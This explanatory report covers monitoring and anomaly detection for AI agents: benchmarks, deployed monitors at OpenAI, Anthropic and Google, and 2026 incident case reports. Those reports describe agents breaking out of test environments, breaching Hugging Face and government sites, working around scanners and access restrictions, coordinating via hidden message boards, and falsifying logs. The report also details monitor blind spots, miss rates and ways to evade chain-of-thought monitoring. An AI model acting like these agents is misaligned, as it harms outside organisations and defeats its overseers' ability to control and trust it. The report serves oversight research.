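Newer benchmarks record errors that agents make by themselves. In *MAADBench*, Ma, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents solve simulated escape rooms that required mathematics, coding, planning and tool use. Every puzzle had a known answer, so a program could label each action as right or wrong. The researchers then tested 25 detection methods on 17,180 actions, 19.7% of them wrong.

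| What the detector learned from | Best method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No labelled examples | LLM judge | 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | Graph-based network | 0.70 |
| A small share (5%) of labelled anomalies | Two neural networks (tie) | 0.80 |
| Fully labelled actions | XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.88 |

Another graph-based method that learned only from normal actions scored 0.42, so using a graph does not guarantee a good result. The gap between the best method with labels and the best without was 0.28, compared with about 0.20 in an earlier benchmark of tabular data.

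Wrong actions in these runs were hard to detect partly because they were often not unusual. In the last step of each puzzle, for example, GPT-4.1 was wrong 58.5% of the time. For methods without labelled anomalies, errors that ruined a puzzle were often harder to detect than harmless ones, apparently because the damaging errors looked plausible in context. Detection was worst, with an average AUROC of 0.51, when an agent chose which puzzle to attempt next, a decision that required planning ahead. The first error in a chain was also slightly harder to detect than the same kind of error by itself, though catching it would prevent the rest.

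*OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 31,264 runs by agents built on six different models. Nearly all of the runs reached the correct result. But in 2,904 of the successful runs (9.3%), the agent did something the researchers classed as anomalous, such as ignoring an error or saving a change before resolving an ambiguity. Checking only the results would have missed these runs.

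General-purpose models were poor at finding anomalous runs. Without special training, they flagged 42% to 50% of the test runs, although only 14.8% were anomalous. GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 0.43. In the *TrajAD* tests, models without special training had flagged too few runs, and one found only 28% of the bad ones. A model apparently needs examples of what its users mean by "anomalous", because it can't work out from the word alone how strict to be.

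Training on labelled runs raised the F1 of Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller model than GPT-5.4, to 0.73. The trained model found 81% of the anomalous runs and flagged 18.2% of all runs, which implies a false-positive rate of about 7%. Some of the flags counted as false positives may have been correct, because the benchmark's labels disagreed with the final human verdict in 6.7% of a sample of 300 runs. These disagreements also meant that the benchmark could not show that a detector had reached the far lower false-positive rates needed when misconduct is rare.

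### New agents and new tools

A detector may flag everything an unfamiliar agent does as abnormal, which engineers call the cold-start problem. An early version of *agentnorm* reportedly flagged 100% of harmless runs by an agent it had not seen before. One of its five detectors flagged any unfamiliar tool, and all of this agent's tools were unfamiliar. Another, which tracked the number of calls, flagged 54% of the runs. The other three flagged none. These results are self-reported and come from a single deployment with only tens of real runs.

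Abbasi and colleagues measured this more carefully. Besides hiding tool names, they trained detectors on four of AgentDrift's five domains, which include banking and email, and tested them on the fifth, where every tool was new. The count-based detector's false-positive rate was 12% to 32% in domains it was trained on and 50% to 72% in new ones.

Part of the cause was that detector's formula, which adds up a weighted count for each known tool. In a new domain, all of these counts are zero, which never happened in training. As a result, the formula multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven for every run, harmless or not.

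A detector that reads the text of each step avoids this fault, because its embedding model can represent unfamiliar tool names. One such detector still ranked runs well in new domains, with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96, but its threshold no longer worked. In three domains, its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 5% and 11%. In the other two, its recall fell from 80% to 62% and 35%.

A company could reset the threshold using recent runs from the new domain. Abbasi and colleagues did this with 200 unlabelled runs, choosing a threshold that would flag the same share of runs as before. The false-positive rate of the count-based detector fell only to between 22% and 31%. The sequence-based detector caught just 12% to 27% of attacks after the change, assuming attacks made up 2% of runs. Resetting the threshold limits the number of flags but does not make the detector better at telling harmless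 runs from attacks.

Other kinds of change harm detection less. In the same study, new tasks with familiar tools made no measurable difference. The detector that Liu and colleagues trained also kept its advantage on runs by a model they had excluded from training, although the tasks came from the same source. In the escape rooms, however, the AUROC of one LLM judge differed by nearly 0.38 depending on which model had produced the runs, while detectors trained on labelled errors varied much less.

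*agentnorm* now treats every new version of an agent as a new agent with its own reference data. Where possible, the package starts from what is normal for other agents, and it switches off detectors for which that comparison would make no sense. Its developers report that this reduced the false-positive rate on the unseen agent from 100% to zero. However, some misbehaviour goes undetected until the package has collected enough normal runs. In tests on a new version, it caught none of 1,000 runs in which the agent repeated a call many times or made extra calls, though it had caught nearly all such runs by agents for which it had reference data.

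This approach also requires the company to know that the agent has changed, but a developer can update a rented model without changing its name. The package therefore includes a test that sends the same prompts at different times and compares the style of the answers. With ten prompts, it distinguished Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Amazon's Nova Pro in 99% of trials, but Claude Haiku 4.5 from Nova Lite in only 47%. An update to a single model might change its style less than a switch to another company's model, and would then take more prompts to detect.

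## What monitoring of deployed agents has found

Unlike benchmark runs, a deployed agent's runs aren't labelled in advance. An operator can review a monitor's flags to learn how many were right, but can't easily count the bad runs it missed, so recall is much harder to measure than precision. OpenAI and Google have published counts or examples of what their monitors flagged, without error rates. Anthropic has published error rates, though some come from very small samples.

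### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described in *How we monitor internal coding agents for misalignment* how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. An LLM judge running on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads the whole trajectory, including the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out as it works. The judge looks for misbehaviour directly instead of learning what is normal from reference data, so it is not strictly an anomaly detector. People review the more serious cases within 30 minutes. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from unusual or local set-ups, is not monitored.

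Secondary accounts put the total at tens of millions of trajectories in about five months, with about 1,000 alarms of moderate severity and none at the highest level. If the total were 20 million, there would be one moderate alarm per 20,000 trajectories. Unless the monitor's recall is known, this figure is a poor guide to the rate of misbehaviour, and so is the absence of severe alarms. With perfect recall, no severe alarms in 20 million trajectories would imply a true rate of severe cases below about 1 in 6.7 million, at the 95% confidence level, but with 10% recall the limit would be about 1 in 670,000.

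The monitor found agents encoding commands in base64, a format that disguises text from simple filters. It also found them calling other copies of themselves to get round restrictions and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI reported no real cases of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

One agent received hundreds of messages asking for the time. It eventually replied with instructions, including one to delete the folder that holds a user's login keys. OpenAI thought this was more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt to hijack whoever was sending the messages. Others who read the record have suggested that the model wanted the messages to stop, or that it was repeating text from its training on such attacks. People disagreed about the cause even though the behaviour was plainly wrong and the complete record was available.

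According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged everything that employees had reported independently, as well as problems they had not reported. This is reassuring, but it does not measure recall, the share of bad trajectories that the monitor flags. Suppose there were 200 bad trajectories and employees reported the 20 most blatant. If the monitor flagged those 20 and 30 of the other 180, it would have caught everything employees reported, but its recall would be only 25%. Agreement with employees would estimate recall only if they noticed a random sample of bad trajectories. They presumably notice the obvious ones, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch. OpenAI says it cannot yet measure the monitor's false-negative rate, the share of bad trajectories it misses, with confidence.

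OpenAI later ran a more direct test, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). After pausing a long-running model that had worked around its restrictions, the company built a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity, but it gave no counts. It had also designed the safeguards in response to incidents like these, so the test is weaker evidence of how well they catch kinds of misbehaviour it had not yet seen.

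If the monitor is the same model as the agent, or a closely related one, it could overlook the same errors, and a scheming model might choose not to report a copy of itself. OpenAI therefore checks each trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models, though this helps only to the extent that the monitors make different mistakes.

### Whether written reasoning supplies the cause

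OpenAI's monitor can read an agent's own account of why it acted, as well as the actions themselves, which are all that some judges see. If an agent writes that it will encode a command so that a filter won't catch it, an investigator learns that the disguise was deliberate. From such records, OpenAI concluded that its models could be too eager to work around restrictions in pursuit of a user's goal. It had seen no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

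Written reasoning helps with detection. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitors that read the reasoning did far better than monitors that read only actions and outputs. But OpenAI defines monitorability as the ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour. The written reasoning is only part of the model's computation, so it can help predict behaviour without fully explaining it. Guan, Wang and colleagues also warn in *Monitoring Monitorability* that the reasoning may become less useful for monitoring if developers change their training methods or data, or keep scaling up their models.

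Training can directly damage this evidence, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that looks good. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded chains of thought during training. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* argues that AI companies need organisational practices that reliably prevent such mistakes before they affect several frontier models.

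The evidence became less favourable during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their written reasoning as reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't use it to mislead a monitor. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, has much more control. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary that quotes the model's system card, reports tests in which models had to follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases, compared with 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking and 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

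OpenAI's new Astra model also became harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that the decline extends to monitors with the full context, which see the model's actions as well as its reasoning and are the kind OpenAI uses in production. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes a finding that merely telling the model about a monitor can lead it to shorten its reasoning disproportionately.

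These results do not show that Astra usually hides its motives. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal reasoning inside unrelated text, so evasion may be limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

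*Astra is hard to monitor* disputes that limit. A model planning something forbidden could write down useful but innocent-looking facts and leave out their purpose. Models may also be able to do a growing range of tasks with little written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on mathematical tasks without a chain of thought. According to the commentary, Astra could handle tasks that take a human about 30 minutes, well above the earlier trend, though it may have met some of the test problems in training.

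A chain of thought is better evidence when it contains an incriminating statement than when it doesn't. An expense agent that writes "this invoice looks forged, but paying it will finish the task" has revealed what it knew and probably what it was trying to do. If it writes only "the invoice matches the order", it may have been fooled or may have left something out. OpenAI's conclusion in March that its agents had no wider motives relied partly on the absence of incriminating statements. That absence was better evidence about those models, which could barely control their reasoning, than it would be about Astra.

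### A classifier that ignores the agent's reasoning

Anthropic made the opposite choice for Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code can ask the user to approve each command that might do damage. In "auto mode", a classifier decides instead, before the command runs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier, a language model, sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a command. It also removes the results of tool calls, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

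In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on "overeager" actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, when its input included the agent's messages and the tool results. Removing the user's messages along with these led to the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for. It needed the request as context, just as a detector needs the information that an export of the payroll table is part of an audit.

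The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and errs on the side of blocking. The second examines only the actions that the first flagged, using the same material but reasoning about it carefully.

| | False-positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls | Share missed of 52 real overeager actions | Share missed of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
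| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only remove flags, so it cannot recover the 6.6% of overeager actions that the first stage missed. It removed about 95% of the false flags, but also about 11% of the correct ones. This is worthwhile because, if one call in 1,000 were dangerous, the share of flags that are correct would rise from about 1% to 17%. The result is also better than one might expect, since the two stages share a model and nearly all of their instructions, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

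The 17% figure represents about 9 misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample, like OpenAI's employee reports, omits actions that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Even a full explanation of why the agent acted would not have shown whether the user had agreed.

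Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one permission request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. In a separate test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic cautions that the 7% miss rate does not apply to real traffic.

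The same announcement says that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, included a blocked action, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. False alarms alone could produce the same figure. If the false-positive rate were 0.4% per call, errors were independent, and each session had about 26 calls, 10% of harmless sessions would include a block. Someone would have to review the blocks to know whether they were useful.

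An outside stress test produced much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondary account, describes an experiment that deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorised ones (20%). Some of the misses occurred because auto mode allows certain actions, including edits to files inside the project, without sending them to the classifier. The published rates imply that 51 of the unauthorised actions never reached the classifier. The classifier missed 64 of the other 91.

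The stress test is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because it was designed to contain ambiguous cases. It also had Claude Opus label the actions and humans verify the labels. But a single miss rate means little without a description of the cases behind it, as the range from 7% to 81% shows. Companies whose agents often work next to data they must not touch should expect results closer to the stress test's than companies whose agents work in isolation should.

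### A cheap first pass over all traffic

Google has built a layered system for other companies' agents, and its first layer is an anomaly detector in the strict sense. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform* reported the launch of Agent Anomaly Detection at Google's 2026 cloud conference. By September it was in private preview, meaning that customers had to apply for access. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes three layers:

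1. Statistical tests and small machine-learning models scan the records of all sessions and pick out the unusual ones.
2. A language model reads those sessions, gives a verdict and explains it in plain language.
3. A closer analysis examines individual tool calls, including their parameters and the state of the run.

Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a user asking an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails, and the agent breaks no explicit rule. The first layer of Google's system flags the session for the number and repetition of its calls. The second identifies the pattern as systematic scraping, the automated copying of a whole collection. The system reports a critical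 "Resource exhaustion" finding with a probability of 95% and recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool.

This explanation is far more useful to an operator than an anomaly score, but it describes only the pattern of requests, not the user's purpose. Someone doing a stocktake could make the same requests as a competitor copying the catalogue, so the operator would still need to find out who the user was and whether they were entitled to see every item.

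Google's overview also doesn't report whether about 95 of every 100 findings with a 95% score turned out to be correct, so the score is not a measured precision. The overview gives no false-positive rate or recall either. Google says it is working on letting customers write their own detectors and test them on past traffic. Customers who label some of that traffic could then measure the error rates themselves.

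As with Anthropic's classifier, Google's first layer limits the whole system's recall. If it flags 40% of bad sessions and the language model recognises 95% of those, the system catches 38%, and even a perfect language model would raise this only to 40%. Anthropic's classifier flags actions that seem dangerous, whereas Google's first layer selects sessions that look statistically unusual. The expense agent that paid a forged invoice in a session of 11 calls might therefore pass Google's first layer, even if the language model would have spotted the forgery. An operator could estimate how many bad sessions the first layer misses by also sending a random sample of unflagged sessions to the language model.

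Google's analysis runs separately from the agent, so it adds no delay but can't stop the call that revealed the wrong behaviour. Help Net Security reports that applications can retrieve the findings and block later calls if severity and probability exceed chosen thresholds. That could interrupt an agent halfway through copying a catalogue, but it would be too late to stop a payment made in a single call.

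### Using flags as training data

Sophos, a computer security company, found another use for anomaly detection after concluding that raw flags caused too many false alarms. In *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, Gelman and Bergeron studied command lines, the typed instructions that start programs. An AI agent that works through a command line leaves similar records, though they did not study agents. Sophos collects about 50 million different command lines a day, and malicious ones are extremely rare.

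Gelman and Bergeron ran three standard outlier tests on a month of this data and removed near-duplicates from the results. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, to label each anomaly as malicious or harmless. The harmless ones were more valuable, because classifiers usually learn from common, simple examples of harmless commands and so tend to mistake rare, complicated ones for attacks. Gelman and Bergeron added the harmless anomalies to the training data of two existing classifiers, one trained on labels from simple text-matching rules and the other on labels from several sources, including customer investigations.

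| Training data | AUROC on cases from real incidents | AUROC on the three weeks after training |
|---|---|---|
| Several sources | 0.614 | 0.998 |
| Several sources, with harmless anomalies | 0.894 | 0.999 |
| Simple rules | 0.707 | 0.999 |
| Simple rules, with harmless anomalies | 0.769 | 0.999 |

The improvement appears only on the incident cases, which experts had labelled. All four classifiers look almost perfect on the later data, including the one that did only slightly better than chance on the incidents. A scaled-down version, which sampled 4 million command lines a day, raised the first classifier's score on incidents to 0.806 but the second's only from 0.707 to 0.708. Gelman and Bergeron say the method significantly reduces false-positive rates, though the AUROCs they report don't show the size of the reduction at any particular threshold.

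The method depends on o3-mini labelling anomalies correctly. Analysts checked a week of anomalies and found that its "harmless" labels were correct nearly 100% of the time. But if 999 of every 1,000 anomalies are harmless, a labeller that called everything harmless would be right 99.9% of the time. The share of malicious commands that o3-mini labelled as harmless matters more, because each of those labels would train the classifier to ignore an attack.

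An operator of AI agents could use false alarms the way Feng and colleagues used their Swahili conversations, if someone first checked that the flagged runs were harmless.

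## Case reports: what was noticed, when, and what followed

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which agents went well beyond what anyone had asked of them. The published accounts are detailed enough to trace individual flags from the first sign to the response. OpenAI's monitors alerted its staff twice before the most serious incident, and after the first alert the staff let the agents continue.

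### A model whose single steps looked acceptable

The model that OpenAI paused and then fitted with a new monitor was a general-purpose research model built to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's July 20 account, staff told the model to post the results of one test only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses. The public benchmark it was working on asked participants to post to GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model followed that instruction instead. It spent an hour looking for a way round the restrictions on outside access, found one and published its results. Earlier models had given up when blocked. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen it and built on it.

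In another case, the model tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately. A scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model then worked around it. OpenAI concluded that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve, which makes this a collective anomaly. But the model concealed nothing from its user. It stated in both its comments and its written reasoning that it was avoiding the scanner, so a judge with the whole trajectory would have had an explicit admission.

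OpenAI credits the discovery to having limited and monitored the model's use. It doesn't say whether a program or a person noticed first, or how long that took. It added the new monitor, which reviews whole trajectories, and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that the failures happened partly because its models remembered instructions less well in long runs. Training the model to remember them kept it within bounds for longer.

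By July 20 the model had been back in limited use for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention. The company made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, though it doesn't say how many there were. Its judgement that the replay test missed only low-severity actions is questionable. One missed action was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on its machine, which did no harm partly because it happened to time out before it could run.

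### The attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, agents from OpenAI broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. The test, called ExploitGym, was supposed to run isolated from the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

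An OpenAI technical report published in August describes two months of earlier signs, starting in May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplies software packages. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team saw instances of this around then. On June 27 an automatic security monitor raised an alert about unusual network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

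The agents had gained administrator access to the service the day before the alert. They kept using it until late on July 4, when their heavy activity made it fail. A second alert followed on July 5. This time responders discovered the compromise, took the service offline and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on July 7. Agents were on the internet again less than 48 hours after the rebuilt service started.

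OpenAI's July repairs addressed the weaknesses in the software, but not why the agents had been looking for weaknesses, which nobody had yet established. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or understand what the communication between agents meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warning signs and to act on them. The response to the June alert was a failure to act, because responders had found the message board and let the run continue.

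No OpenAI monitor detected the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an intruder had broken in, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's security monitor flagged unusual account activity on the package service. The activity was part of a separate series of actions against OpenAI's own systems that had begun on July 9, and nothing at the time connected it with Hugging Face. At 16:48, almost five hours after the alert, an agent created another administrator account.

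Responders began to contain the agents early on July 20, about half a day after the alert. They removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked the company to revoke them. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible when Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked the credentials.

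Stopping the agents completely took longer. OpenAI halted ExploitGym on July 20, and by July 23 staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the model family mainly responsible. On July 25 the company stopped all training and use of the main model. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

### Two explanations of the same attack

OpenAI contained the agents before it knew why they had acted. Explanations came 37 days later, on August 26, in OpenAI's own report and in an outside investigation by two researchers from the AI safety research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research. The outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined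 the attack.

Both reports attribute the behaviour to impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board were among these 198. OpenAI also found that agents that could reason for longer were more likely to join the board, and that earlier training had sometimes rewarded models for probing their surroundings.

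The reports differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, but believed that the scorer would also read their records and reject answers they had obtained improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. Hiding the solutions would remove the motive OpenAI describes, but might do little to deter agents that want to learn how the scorer works.

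The outside investigation was tightly limited. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that no redaction was important to their conclusions except where noted. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13. Its own investigation process was out of scope, so the account of how its staff handled the alerts comes from OpenAI alone.

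OpenAI claims that its current monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and the company's earlier monitoring of reasoning had focused on coding agents rather than research tests. But OpenAI made the claim with hindsight and gave no false-positive rate. An extra day's warning would also have helped only if responders had acted on it, and on June 27 they had two weeks' warning.

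### Incidents that came to light much later

An OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18. The Indian Express reports that the agent's task was to summarise publicly available data on medical spending. When the site blocked one route, the agent tried another. OpenAI learned of this in August, while it was reviewing its models' past activity, and told the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after the event.

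On September 25, OpenAI disclosed similar incidents on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two from the summer. In one, agents went beyond their instructions while collecting data from the Department of Education. In the other, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Neither case appears to have exposed non-public information. Transluce, an outside evaluator, reported separately that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

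Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests, in incidents dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the breaches to tests set up incorrectly. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's first announcement about Hugging Face. That timing suggests that Anthropic found the breaches by reviewing old records, although it could also have been alerted at the time and disclosed them late.

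### The September run and the two pauses

On September 20, an internal OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot through a gap in the restrictions on its internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the company's monitor detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. This caused confusion about whether it was meant to stop, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. OpenAI traced the gap to a configuration error, which doesn't explain why the model contacted the chatbot.

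OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and some other uses of its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) notes that OpenAI's incident report links the pause to the escape on September 20. The dates support this, because the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, which puts the start on September 20. News of the pause broke on September 25, hours after the disclosures about US government sites, and Condon's report presents the two together.

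This was the second pause in three months. On July 20, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, and some of the work later resumed, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In August, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold then.

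Both pauses gave OpenAI time to look for faults beyond the one that had set off the alarm. In September it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They succeeded in several ways, reaching the live internet and communicating between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed these faults before it resumed. It found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though they might be able to do so with more effort.

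The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found new weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year and published them on October 22. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had since repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

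The company has also replaced the stop mechanism that failed. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and halts it automatically if the system breaks down. In September, this could have saved most of two and a half hours if someone had decided promptly to intervene. It would have made no difference on June 27, when the staff decided not to stop the run.

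### How long each case took

The table separates what was first noticed in each case from what followed. It lists the earlier compromise of OpenAI's package service, the attack on Hugging Face and the attack on OpenAI's own systems as three cases because different people or systems noticed each one.

| Case | Began | First noticed by | Time until noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-running model | Not published | OpenAI, during monitored use | Not published | OpenAI paused access, then restored it |
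| OpenAI's package service | June 26 | Automatic monitor | 1 day | OpenAI took it offline 8 days after the alert |
| Hugging Face | July 11 | Outside victim | At most 5 days | OpenAI traced it to its agents after 9 days |
| OpenAI's own systems | July 9 | Automatic monitor | 10 days | Containment began about half a day later |
| Australian Medicare | June 18 | Later review, apparently | 6 to 11 weeks | OpenAI told the government after 12 weeks |
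| US government sites | Summer | Later review, apparently | Not published | OpenAI warned the agencies |
| Anthropic's tests | April | Later review, probably | Up to 4 months | Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30 |
| OpenAI training run | September 20 | Automatic monitor | Apparently the same day | Staff stopped it about 2.5 hours later |

Cases that a review uncovers are bound to have long delays, so the table can't show how much faster monitors are in general. But automatic monitors caught three of the eight cases, which contradicts the security executive Zack Korman's argument in ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* that OpenAI had all the logs and "still didn't catch any of this". In the first of those three cases, most of the delay came after the alert.

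These eight cases are also a selected sample. Companies disclose incidents that harmed outsiders, that outsiders had noticed, or that were too serious to keep quiet. When a monitor stops an agent in time, nobody is harmed, so the operator has little reason to publish the case. Suppose a monitor stops 90 of 100 incidents within minutes and a review later finds the other 10. If the company publishes only those 10, the monitor appears to have caught nothing, although its recall was 90%. The roughly 1,000 moderate alarms from OpenAI's routine monitoring may include many incidents that were caught but not published.

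Incidents that nobody has found yet are also missing, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is using AI to search 50 petabytes of records, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and has notified over 100 organisations of possible unauthorised activity. Any incident from June that this search has not yet found will have gone unnoticed for longer than the Medicare case. ITPro says OpenAI and Anthropic could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches, but gives no basis for the figure.

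Nobody has published a matching set of false alarms either, in which a company stopped an agent and then found that it had done nothing wrong, so the cases cannot show how often containment was a mistake. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and open the most serious incidents to independent investigators, which would partly fill this gap. METR had itself documented dozens more incidents across all the major companies.

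### Four kinds of behaviour that monitors tend to miss

Chetan Arora, a software and security academic at Monash University, told the Indian Express that current monitors are particularly likely to miss four things:

- slow, persistent attempts that never look dramatic enough to raise an alarm
- coordination that is visible only across a group of agents
- an agent's changes to its own activity logs
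- the use of an authorised tool for a purpose nobody intended

Persistence played a part in both the long-running model's hour of searching and the Medicare case. Arora thinks a monitor should treat a refusal followed by a different approach as a red flag. This rule would have flagged the Medicare agent, but honest agents also try again when a page fails to load or a password has expired. A useful rule would have to distinguish a refusal of permission from an ordinary error. Even then, its precision would depend on how often harmless agents are refused permission.

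The Hugging Face attack best fits the description of group coordination, though Arora goes too far when he says the individual agents did not look suspicious. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer, a model that checks risky tool calls, on a set of the trajectories and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. A monitor of single agents would have missed the scale of the activity. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had sent over 1,000 messages between them. A simple count of activity on the package service might have revealed this, but the July 5 alert came only after the volume of activity had brought the service down.

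The evidence on altered logs is mixed. Arora cites a finding that about one in five of the agents tried to tamper with their records. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. All were small, and the command shown was not the one the agent ran. OpenAI maintains that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. If so, the monitors' copy was intact, but an investigator who relied on the agents' own transcripts would still have read some false entries.

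The package service is also an example of an authorised tool used for an unintended purpose. Agents were allowed to use it because they needed it to install software, and at first their access also let them leave messages there. A detector fitted to records from May or June might even have learned to treat the messages as normal. Arora proposes defining more precisely what an agent may do, because a monitor "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". OpenAI's instruction to post only to Slack was a clear boundary of this kind. The model crossed it anyway, but a monitor given the instruction could have detected the violation without determining why it happened.

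Arora's list concerns what monitors fail to notice, so it doesn't cover the alert of June 27. The Indian Express also describes METR's account of how a monitor that checks each action can fail. The action may fall outside the monitor's criteria, never reach the monitor, or evade it. Or the monitor may flag the action correctly, but a human reviewer may decide it is harmless.

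## How people respond to alarms that give no cause

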